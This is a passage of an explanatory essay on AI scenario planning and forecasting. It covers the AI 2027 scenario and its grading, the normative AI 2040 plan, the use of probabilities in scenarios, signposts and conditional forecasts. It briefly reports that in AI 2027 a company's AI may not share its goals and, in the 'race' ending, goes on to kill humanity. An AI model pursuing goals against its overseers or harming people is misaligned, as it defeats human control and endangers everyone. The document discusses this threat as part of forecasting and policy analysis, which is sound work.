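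### AI 2027, a single predicted path

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead describes one detailed path, month by month in places. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario in April 2025. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its AI research. In October 2027 the company must decide whether to keep using its newest AI, which may not share its goals, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything) arrives by the end of the year, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts the AI down and people keep control, but very few of them hold the power.

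Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote each period before starting the next, without aiming at a particular ending, then threw the draft away and repeated the process. They drew on trend extrapolation, war games and expert comments. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

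Such detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true as written. If a story contains six independent developments, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. *AI 2027* contains far more than six. A sensible reader therefore asks whether events are moving in the direction the scenario describes, and how fast, rather than whether every detail will happen.

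The date in the title also caused confusion. The authors thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but they put the chance of it arriving after 2027 at more than half. One of them, Scott Alexander, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as a fast scenario at about the 80th percentile, with a roughly 80% chance that events would go more slowly.

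### Grading a story

Most scenario writers never go back to grade their scenarios, but AI Futures Project, to its credit, did. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates how fast the world was moving compared with the story, with 100 per cent meaning that events were on schedule. The overall figure for the quantitative predictions was about 65 per cent, and the team judged most of the qualitative ones to be on track.

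| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The scenario puts superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, those 32 months become 49, which moves the date to about May 2029. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, so it adjusted its estimate further, to mid-2030.

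The 65 per cent figure is disputable for several reasons, most of which the team sets out itself. The team averaged by category, which gave 58 to 66 per cent, so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15, would not dominate. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Progress on METR's time horizon was 104 per cent of the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the team's original model, but 66 per cent when compared with the graph the team had published, which contained an error. The computing power figures are also open to dispute because outsiders do not know how large the companies' biggest training runs are.

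The hardest quantity to grade was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. It scored badly mainly because the team had revised its estimate of what uplift had been at the start of 2025, so the score is little evidence of how fast anything changed during the year. The evidence on uplift is also poor. A randomised trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median twofold speed-up in their coding, but people's impressions of their own productivity are not very reliable.

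By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace higher, at 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the rise may come from dropping the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-Bench Verified. They also recorded clear failures. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but this had not happened. The largest error was about public concern, which had barely moved on the survey they had chosen. The forecasters in the AI Digest's 2025 survey made the same mistake.

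On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI might be speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. They relied on METR, which had estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the five months are far from certain. All the forecasters on the team now expected an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

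The team's own expectations had changed in the meantime. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding slipped to late 2029 during 2025, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought it forward to mid-2028. A written scenario has the advantage of staying the same when its writers change their minds, so anyone can still compare it with events.

The qualitative parts are much harder to score. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the project and expected slower progress, found an "unnerving number of parallels" with real events in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). In the scenario, for instance, an AI trained to write code turns out to be a good hacker, and Anthropic reported the same of its Claude Mythos Preview model. But FutureSearch also counted the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic as a parallel, although the scenario's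 passage is about individual safety sympathisers who lose their positions inside a company. A reader who looks for resemblances in a long story will find some, and nobody had specified beforehand what would count as a match. FutureSearch admitted that it could not measure the story's accuracy, and it made its forecast for superhuman programmers only a year earlier, moving it from 2032 to 2031.

### Plan A and backcasting

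In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a normative scenario subtitled "Plan A", which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the US and China agree to prevent a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the agreement is a "verified slowdown", under which several companies in several countries develop AI gradually. Even with the slowdown, growth is explosive, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

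*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from AI Futures Project, recommends writing a policy proposal as a story because a policy can sound good in a summary but turn out to be unworkable when somebody has to write down, step by step, what happens next. The writer also checks whether each government and company in the story is acting in its own interests. If one of them has an obvious reason to cheat and does not, the writer needs to explain why.

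The group found a flaw in its own plan this way. It wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. While working out the details, the writers realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop that technology, several steps earlier in the plan. They would probably have missed this timing problem if they had only written a list of recommendations.

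The same treatment would reveal problems in the ministry's retraining plan. Past automation created new jobs for displaced workers, so retraining them made sense. But if AI can do office work in general, the writer has to say which jobs the retrained workers will move into, whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long before AI or robots can do them too.

In backcasting, the planner first describes a chosen future and then works backwards, asking at each step what must already be in place. The Canadian researcher John Robinson introduced the term in 1982 for energy planning, where extending current trends would only have produced more of the same. A backcast of *AI 2040* might begin with a working agreement in force. The agreement requires inspectors who can detect secret training runs, and the inspectors need monitoring equipment. Somebody must pay to develop that equipment years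 before the agreement starts, so the backcast ends with an item in next year's budget.

*AI 2040* runs forwards from the present, year by year, but uses a backcasting step to repair the verification problem. Working backwards exposes missing preparations, but finding people who would not behave as the plan needs them to requires working forwards.

The plan is most vulnerable on the second count. In a Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo said that the scenario was deliberately a bit optimistic about governments' choices. One reader commented on the announcement that the scenario assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and that it leaves out a US government takeover of the AI companies, which many politicians might prefer. The objection is fair by the group's own test of following everyone's incentives. The group accepts that a plausible story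 does not prove a policy good. It compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which lets the client reject unworkable designs but does not win the contract. It also warns that the writers may become too attached to one path and recommend policies that work only on that path.

### Role-play and the surrounding society

In a role-play or war game, players take the parts of governments and companies, each with its own aims, and a facilitator works out the results of their moves. The players respond to one another, so a single writer doesn't have to imagine how every rival will react. The AI Futures Project runs such exercises partly because players who pursue their own interests tend to produce stories in which no one is generous without a reason.

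*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the alternatives. Novels and films are plentiful and imaginative, but they have to entertain, they tend to show robots rather than invisible software, and nobody holds their creators to account for misleading the public. Experts' books contain careful arguments but tend to reflect a single discipline and have a poor record of prediction. Expert surveys show what experts believe but not why. Avin concluded that realistic role-play, built on data and open to people from different fields, was receiving too little attention, and this led to the game Intelligence Rising. But role-play takes skilled facilitators and a lot of the participants' time, and gaps in the players' knowledge can derail it. Each session also produces only one path, which may depend more on the players' personalities than on the situation.

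All these methods can still put too much weight on the technology. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, ask what would have happened if physicists had made the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s. The same bomb would have appeared during the Depression, with Germany and Japan rearming, instead of at the end of a world war, so nobody could have worked out its effects from the physics alone.

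Virmajoki, of the Finland Futures Research Centre in Turku, and Laakkonen therefore propose writing two separate sets of scenarios, one for AI and one for the setting in which people will use it, and then "injecting" each AI scenario into each setting. Three AI scenarios and four settings would give twelve combinations. Their example is software that finds unexpected links between research fields. It could lead to new collaborations in a university that is already breaking down barriers between departments, but would change very little in one whose departments protect their own fields. The method resembles the ministry's grid, except that it describes society through a set of full stories instead of a single axis marked slow or fast. The proposal is conceptual, and the example does not test it.

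### What would count as success

A predictive scenario succeeds if events follow it closely enough, and the grading of *AI 2027* shows how much the verdict depends on how close a match is required. An exploratory set needs a different standard. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau", AI progress has largely stalled by late 2026, which did not happen. The set is not a failure for that reason, because some of the other four scenarios involve rapid progress. It would fail if events took a course that none of the five had prepared readers for. But a writer can always cover more possibilities by adding scenarios, so a useful set must also change a decision for the better, as the grid did for the imaginary ministry.

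Success is hardest to define for a normative scenario. If governments ignore *AI 2040* and the race continues, events will neither confirm nor refute the plan. Its assumptions can still be wrong, though. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, for example, the plan's timetable would have been wrong however good its goal.

Some of the evidence from controlled experiments on how scenarios affect people's judgement is discouraging. People tend to rate an event as more likely when they can easily picture it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high,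 although a suspension that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. A vivid account like *AI 2027* could mislead its readers in the same way.

Working through several scenarios seems to have better effects. In experiments that the management scholar Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, people who did so gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that a scenario exercise made management students less likely to change their choice when the same options were worded differently. These benefits don't show that a government with scenarios makes better decisions about AI. That would be hard to test, because a ministry makes few decisions of that size, waits years for the results, and never finds out what would have happened without scenarios.

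## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Planners and forecasters have disagreed for half a century about whether scenarios should carry probabilities. People who learned scenario planning at Shell generally refuse to attach them. Forecasters tend to think that a scenario without a probability gives a decision-maker very little to act on. The Centre for Future Generations chose not to say how likely its five AI scenarios were, while a co-author of *AI 2027* estimated roughly how likely events were to unfold more slowly than in the story.

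### Plausible and probable

A plausible future is one that could come about by a credible path, whatever its probability. A probability is a number from 0 to 1. If a list of outcomes covers every possibility and no two can happen together, their probabilities must add to 1. Adding a requirement to an outcome never makes it more probable.

A scenario can be plausible but improbable. Suppose a country has one advanced chip factory. A fire that closes it for a year is plausible, because factories do catch fire and the machines inside take many months to replace. But if only one such factory in 500 has a fire like that each year, the chance of it happening next year is 0.2 per cent. Conversely, something important that no scenario writer has described will very probably happen in the 2030s, even though nobody can now give a plausible account of it.

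Adding detail to a scenario can also make it more plausible but less probable. Explaining how the fire started and why no spare machines were available makes the closure easier to believe, because readers can see how it could happen. But the full account is less probable than the closure alone, because it requires every added detail to be true as well.

### The case against numbers

Opponents of assigning probabilities to scenarios note that probabilities must add up to 1, which requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. They argue that nobody can write such a list for an open future, because people may do things that no one has yet imagined. In their view, anyone who assigns probabilities is dividing 100 per cent among too few outcomes. They also warn that readers will mistake the figures for knowledge and prepare only for the most likely scenario.

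Derbyshire reports in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that Shell's planners deliberately left probabilities out of their scenarios in the 1970s, because participants lost interest in any future with a low probability, even one that could do the company great damage. Pierre Wack, who led the work, reportedly called probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

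The British economist G. L. S. Shackle had already worked out a theory that suited them. He distinguished repeatable events, such as coin tosses, from what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which they are made. Tossing a coin enough times shows how often it lands heads. But Shell could not cut its refining capacity a hundred times to see how often that paid off, because doing it once changed both the company and its market.

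For such decisions, Shackle proposed measuring potential surprise. The decision-maker asks, "How surprised would I be if this happened, given how I see the world today?" The answer ranges from zero, for something that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for something that seems impossible. Suppose a planner in the labour ministry has listed three futures for clerical jobs, and a colleague suggests a fourth.

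| Clerical jobs in 2036 | Probability at first | Probability after the fourth idea | Potential surprise (0 to 10), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most survive | 50% | 45% | 0 |
| They shrink slowly | 30% | 27% | 0 |
| They vanish within a few years | 20% | 18% | 3 |
| They survive because the law requires a human signature | Not considered | 10% | 1 (once considered) |

To add the fourth future, the planner has to lower the probabilities of the other three, although nothing has happened to make those futures less possible. The surprise scores can stay as they are because they don't have to add up to a fixed total.

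In Shackle's approach, a decision-maker compares strategies by looking at one possible gain and one possible loss for each. These are the outcomes that stand out most because they are both large and unsurprising. Scenario planners who build stories around extreme but plausible outcomes do something similar, and Shackle wrote to Shell's chief economist about the "essential unity" of the two approaches.

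The theory has a serious gap, though. In the table, "most survive" and "they shrink slowly" both score zero. If the ministry can prepare for only one of them, and the stakes are about equal, it can't use the scores to choose between them. Most economists instead adopted subjective probability, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief and so can apply to events that happen only once.

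### The case for numbers

Supporters of probabilities reply that planners give some scenarios more weight than others even when they assign no numbers. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) draws on more than 100 scenario projects, most of which used a probability-based method from the research organisation Battelle. Teams that don't use numbers are supposed to treat all their scenarios equally, but Millett found that teams and executives drift towards the ones they find most interesting, which usually reflect the company's habits and wishful thinking. Putting a probability on each scenario makes them consider likely futures they would rather ignore.

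Stating probabilities also reveals disagreements. Two advisers may both call a cyberattack on the banks plausible when one thinks it has a 5 per cent chance and the other 50 per cent. They could finish a workshop without discovering this. If they write down percentages, they will notice the difference and can ask each other why, and somebody can later check whose estimate was closer.

Millett's experience and that of the Shell planners conflict on whether probabilities narrow or widen people's attention, so they cannot settle the question. Millett describes what he saw in his own projects, and neither he nor the planners ran a controlled comparison. Both sides also had methods to sell.

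### How detail misleads

The five-step story discussed earlier begins with cheap translation software and ends with legislators bringing human translators back. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only about a 33 per cent chance, because the probabilities multiply. A reader who finds each step likely may still feel that the whole story is about 80 per cent likely.

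The ending may still be more likely than 33 per cent, because legislators could also bring translators back after a union campaign or a court ruling, and a forecast of the ending has to include those routes. A percentage printed beside a scenario is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says whether it refers to the whole story or only to its ending.

Dividing an outcome into many detailed versions causes a different error. In research for a 2005 book, Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for Japan's economy. As Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* recounts, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent, which is impossible for mutually exclusive outcomes. The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their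 probabilities for things that did not happen.

"Foxes" who specialised in the subject were the most affected. Tetlock uses the term for experts who draw on many ideas, and calls those who rely on one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte adds that more detailed scenarios made the problem worse. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 per cent, turning an estimate of 30 per cent into 19, but the estimates would still be distorted if those for the most vivid outcomes had risen the most.

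The scenario exercise inflated the experts' beliefs, and would have done so even if nobody had asked for percentages. Tetlock could detect the problem because their probabilities added up to more than 100 percent. Opponents of using numbers can argue that nobody should trust probabilities given just after such an exercise, but the same doubt applies to beliefs that experts express in words.

Training seems to make forecasters more accurate. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in a tournament that began in 2011. Participants were randomly assigned to scenario training, probability training or a control group with no training. The scenario training took about 45 minutes and taught people to think of more possible futures and to keep the probabilities of exclusive outcomes from exceeding 100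 per cent in total. The probability training included how to start from the frequency of similar past events. Over the first year, people with scenario training were more accurate than the control group, and people with probability training did better still. The gains were modest. Among forecasters working alone, the average scores in a question's first week were 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The experiment does not show whether imagining more futures helped or whether the warning about totals accounts for all of the gain from scenario training.

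### The climate panel's emissions scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Six modelling teams had built them from four storylines about population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* describes all 40 as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". The IPCC reasoned, much as Shackle had, that researchers always leave out things they do not know about, and that nobody can quantify that kind of uncertainty.

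Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected to scenarios without probabilities. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises the argument that if experts do not supply probabilities, decision-makers will make up their own without the techniques experts use to control known biases. Schneider pointed out that it is no use telling policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth without saying how likely that is. Some of the IPCC's own guidance supported him. *Building Experience with Subjective Methods* recommended an approach he had helped to design, in which authors state their subjective judgements openly and link them to numbers where they can.

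Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Nature* on 5 July 2001 with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes, "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

Fifteen days later, Wigley and Raper (2001) published probabilities for future global warming in *Science*. They needed a probability for each emissions scenario to do the calculation. Since the IPCC had provided none, they assumed that the 35 scenarios they used were equally likely.

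If scenarios are assumed to be equally likely, the resulting probabilities depend on how one counts them. The IPCC team divided its rapid-growth storyline into three groups, to explore different energy technologies, and kept each of the other three storylines as one group. If the four storylines are equally likely, rapid growth has a 25 per cent chance. If the six groups are equally likely, it has a 50 per cent chance. Counting individual scenarios, as Wigley and Raper did, gives more weight to whichever storyline the modellers happened to run most often. Some scenario planners who reject probabilities also tell managers to consider every scenario equally likely, which makes the same assumption without calculating the probabilities it implies.

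*Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) reports a later survey of 44 specialists, recruited at a 2016 workshop in Venice. They built or used a newer generation of scenarios, which were also published without probabilities. The participants compared six ranges of emissions for 2100, two at a time, and said how much more likely one was than the other. Thirty-eight gave answers consistent enough to analyse. These experts clearly did not think the ranges equally likely, but they differed widely from one another.

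This mostly supports Schneider. When the scenarios were published without probabilities, later users supplied cruder ones, while the specialists' more informed judgements stayed private. Schneider's worry about policymakers' biases was also reasonable, since delegates at the 2015 Paris climate conference made the same kind of error as Tetlock's experts and gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent. Some users also need probabilities to do their work. Engineers who build a sea wall to withstand all but a one-in-100-year flood have to know how likely the highest emissions are, because the highest sea levels depend on them.

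The specialists' disagreement, however, supports the case against probabilities. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) opposed a plan to give policymakers probabilities that represented a scientific consensus. They described climate policy as a case of deep uncertainty, in which the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. They feared that policymakers would treat any published distribution as fact, or believe only the experts whose numbers suited their politics. They accepted probabilities for some physical quantities, such as how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles, for which researchers can compare their models with data. They objected mainly to probabilities for what people and economies will do over a century. The panel could have met part of their objection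 by publishing the whole spread of expert opinion instead of one agreed figure.

### Which objections survive

The demand for a complete list is easier to meet than Shackle thought. A forecast of whether AI will do most clerical work by 2035 needs only two outcomes, yes and no. For a longer list, the planner can add "anything else". In the ministry's example, a planner who had reserved 15 per cent for unknown possibilities could have taken the fourth future's 10 per cent from that reserve without changing the other three probabilities. Shackle dismissed this kind of catch-all as an admission that the list was incomplete. He was right that it is one, and nobody has a good way to decide how large the reserve should be. But a planner who leaves it out has in effect set it at zero, which is almost certainly too low.

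The objection is stronger against putting percentages on a set of stories. Five detailed stories cannot cover every possible future, and their combined chance of happening as written may be tiny, so dividing 100 per cent among them makes no sense. Planners have to give probabilities to broader groups of futures, with boundaries that somebody can check. The ministry's grid would work if its planners defined "slow" and "fast" exactly.

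Shackle's point about unrepeatable decisions also needs qualifying. Nobody can rerun Shell's decision, but others can check a forecaster's calibration across probabilities for hundreds of different one-off events. But the evidence comes mostly from short-range questions. Those in the tournament stayed open for an average of 102 days, so they provide little evidence about probabilities for 2050. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the tournament research was meant to help intelligence analysts and never to estimate the odds of extreme events. It rewards people for being right without raising many false alarms. Nassim Taleb, their best-known critic, wants warnings of dangers to the whole system and will accept many false alarms to get them. Tetlock and colleagues regard the two aims as complementary.

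People who look only at the most likely future are misusing probabilities. A 5 per cent chance of losing £40 billion is an expected loss of £2 billion, while a 60 per cent chance of losing £1 billion is an expected loss of only £600 million. If Shell's managers ignored the unlikely futures anyway, its planners had a good practical reason to withhold the probabilities from them, but that reason may not apply to a finance ministry full of economists.

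### Asking for surprises

Derbyshire reports that the scenario-planning researchers Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin traced the disagreement to cultural differences in whether people prefer words or numbers, whether they think prediction is possible, and whether they see scenario work as an art or a science. In a 2014 article, Ramírez and Selin urged planners to stop treating plausibility and probability as an either/or choice and to try more ways of combining them.

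In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of word matters as much as planners believe. They gave 264 people diagrams of the forces behind Covid deaths in England and house prices in the UK, and asked each person for a high and a low value several months ahead. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and a third "surprising" ones. Some diagrams were simple and others complex, so each cell in the table below contains two averages.

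| Wording | Gap between high and low house price | Gap between high and low monthly Covid deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 and £85,000 | 5,100 and 5,200 |
| Plausible | £83,000 and £100,000 | 4,000 and 10,700 |
| Surprising | £174,000 and £213,000 | 10,100 and 39,900 |

Asking for "plausible" values produced slightly wider ranges than asking for "probable" ones for house prices, and made no reliable difference for deaths. This is awkward for the Shell tradition, whose followers use the word "plausible" to stretch people's thinking beyond what seems likely. Asking for surprising values widened the ranges much more. Derbyshire and colleagues therefore suggest that planners ask for surprising extremes at the stage where they now ask for plausible ones.

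The participants were graduates recruited online, not experienced planners, and a few enormous guesses inflated the largest figure for deaths. The experiment also measured only how wide the ranges were. Wider ranges are not always better, since a very wide one can contain the right answer without showing any skill at forecasting. Thinking hard about unusual futures also made Tetlock's experts overestimate how likely those futures were. It would be sensible to ask for surprises first and estimate probabilities later, in a separate step, checking that they don't add up to more than 100%.

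Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes’ A Treatise on Probability*, propose reporting how much evidence lies behind a judgement, which the economist John Maynard Keynes called its weight. They borrow an example of a woman deciding whether to bet on two tennis matches. She knows everything about the players in one match and judges them evenly matched, but she has never heard of the players in the other. She might give each player a 50 per cent chance in both matches, yet many people in her position would bet only on the first. Similarly, if the ministry puts the chance of rapid job losses at 50 per cent after years of good data, more research is unlikely to change the figure much, and the ministry may as well decide now. If it gives the same figure because nobody has studied the question, a few months of research could be worth more than any of the retraining courses.

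## How scenarios and forecasts are combined for decisions

A ministry can use scenarios to explore what might go wrong by 2036, but they don't show which future is getting closer. A forecast gives the probability of one narrow event without explaining why that event would matter. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed using the two together. Scenario writers describe several long-range futures. Analysts then look for nearer events that would be more likely if the world were heading towards one of those futures rather than the others, and forecasters estimate the probability of each event.

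An event of this kind is a signpost. Signposts are useful because even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away. They can say something about China next year, but it isn't useful to ask them what China will be like in 2050. The questions put to forecasters also have to be exact enough that a genuine clairvoyant could answer them without asking what they meant.

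Scoblic and Tetlock illustrated the idea with four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, which ranged from "triumphant" to "imploding". Their signposts for the triumphant future included whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023. Neither happened. The growth question was a weak signpost because growth that fast was unlikely in any of the four futures, so a "no" did little to distinguish between them.

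People also tend to miss important events while they are happening. Axios' *A new science of prediction* gives the example of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, whose inventors won a Nobel Prize in 2020. No journalist wrote about the original paper when it came out in 2012.

In 2026 RAND and Metaculus turned the idea into a five-step procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. Project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the officials who will use the results first agree on the topic, period and scope. They then write scenarios in the usual way and break each one down into drivers (the forces behind it) and signals that would show those forces at work. They turn the signals into questions with definite answers and keep those with the highest value of information, meaning the ones whose answers would most improve the decision.

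The third step is to map each question to its signal and driver. The team then feeds the forecasters' probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios, and rechecks its assumptions whenever a question has a surprising answer. Finally, it briefs the decision-makers at a time that suits their planning cycle, and the process starts again.

Some scenario planners also want scenarios combined with forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* calls on governments to pair scenario exercises with "specific, quantified projections", although the centre did not assign probabilities to its own AI scenarios.

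### From scenario to signpost to trigger

One example is the labour ministry's retraining courses, which worked well only if AI spread quickly but improved slowly. Suppose the ministry has defined "slow" and "fast" exactly and given each of its four futures a probability. Its analysts suggest two signposts for the end of 2027. One is a fall of at least 30 per cent in clerical job vacancies. The other is an AI system passing an accounts test, in which it keeps small firms' books for six months and auditors find no more errors than in books kept by people. All the numbers below are invented.

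| Capability growth, adoption | Probability now | Chance that vacancies fall | Probability after a fall | Chance that AI passes | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 30% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| Slow, fast (courses work) | 30% | 30% | 32% | 10% | 7% |
| Fast, slow | 20% | 10% | 7% | 90% | 43% |
| Fast, fast | 20% | 80% | 56% | 90% | 43% |

To update a future's probability, the analysts multiply it by the chance of seeing the signpost in that future, then divide by the sum of these products for all four futures. After a fall in vacancies, the probability of the most disruptive future rises from 20 per cent to (0.2 × 0.8)/0.285, or 56 per cent.

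A fall in vacancies should not affect the decision about the courses, even though it nearly triples the probability of the most disruptive future. Suppose the courses gain £600 million, after costs, in the future where they work and lose £200 million in any other. Their expected value today is 0.3 × 600 − 0.7 × 200, or £40 million, so the ministry should fund them. The future where they work has a probability of 32 per cent if vacancies fall and 29 per cent if they don't. The courses are worth funding either way, so the vacancies question has no value of information for this decision.

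The accounts test is worth much more. If AI passes, the probability of the future where the courses work drops to 7 per cent, and the ministry should cancel them. If AI fails, that probability rises to 47 per cent. Waiting for the result, and cancelling if AI passes, raises the ministry's expected gain from £40 million to £100 million, so the result is worth £60 million minus the cost of waiting until the end of 2027.

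A trigger is a signpost value, fixed in advance, at which officials take or review a decision. The ministry could announce that it will cancel the courses if AI passes the accounts test. It could use the fall in vacancies to trigger another decision, such as putting more money into unemployment insurance. The ministry can also act on the forecasts before either event happens. If forecasters put the chance of a pass at 80 per cent, staff can start designing shorter courses months ahead.

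Sarma and colleagues suggest revising plans that assume AGI is far off if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a particular response, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and the right response depends on the circumstances. They also point out that AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, without any dramatic change in policy.

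That history could equally support firmer commitments, since officials may have failed to act because nothing obliged them to. One compromise would be to require an automatic review, with the result published within, say, 60 days. This would make the signpost harder to ignore without forcing a foolish response.

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, so a signpost that appears one year before mass job losses would be too late to pass a similar law. Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait for measurable effects on jobs before they expand retraining and unemployment insurance, but must build the capacity to do so years earlier.

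### Conditional forecasts

A minister who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance can't tell from that whether a new law would change the chance. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why decision-makers have underused forecasts. A conditional forecast is an estimate of what will happen if somebody adopts a particular policy. Comparing it with a forecast of the same outcome without the policy gives an estimate of the policy's effect.

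On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and was not responding to a specific incident.

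A day later, the AI Futures Project published Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, which estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the team thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

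The team used the same model to assess waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new AI model for AI research. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day period. Continuing this throughout the acceleration of AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei has proposed as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and the estimates for the legal requirement generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The ranking of the policies is probably more reliable than the number of days, since an error in the team's model would tend to affect the estimates for all of them.

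The estimate also leaves out most of the reasons for the delay. If six weeks of security work prevents the theft of the model, the delay may have been well worth it even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. To find out, someone would have to ask forecasters how likely a theft is with and without the extra work.

Conditional forecasts from a crowd can also make a helpful policy look harmful, because governments do not adopt policies at random. Suppose that half of all years are alarming and half are calm, and that parliament passes a safety law in 90 per cent of the alarming years and 10 per cent of the calm ones. The law reduces the chance of a serious AI accident from 40 to 30 per cent in an alarming year and from 10 to 5 per cent in a calm one. A forecaster who knew all this, but not which kind of year was coming, would still correctly give a 27.5 per cent chance of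 an accident if the law passes and 13 per cent if it doesn't, because parliament passes the law mostly in alarming years. The organisers can avoid this problem by specifying the circumstances first and asking about an alarming year with the law and an alarming year without it.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If the law passes, nobody finds out what would have happened without it, so half of the forecasts can never be scored. Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, considers conditional forecasts a plausible way for governments to compare policies, but acknowledges that nobody has rigorously studied how well they work.

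### Choosing under deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, officials have no agreed probabilities, so they cannot choose the policy with the best expected result. Popper's *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (2022) argues that prediction fails when officials need it most, which is when there are many options, the system is complex and experts disagree about what the data mean.

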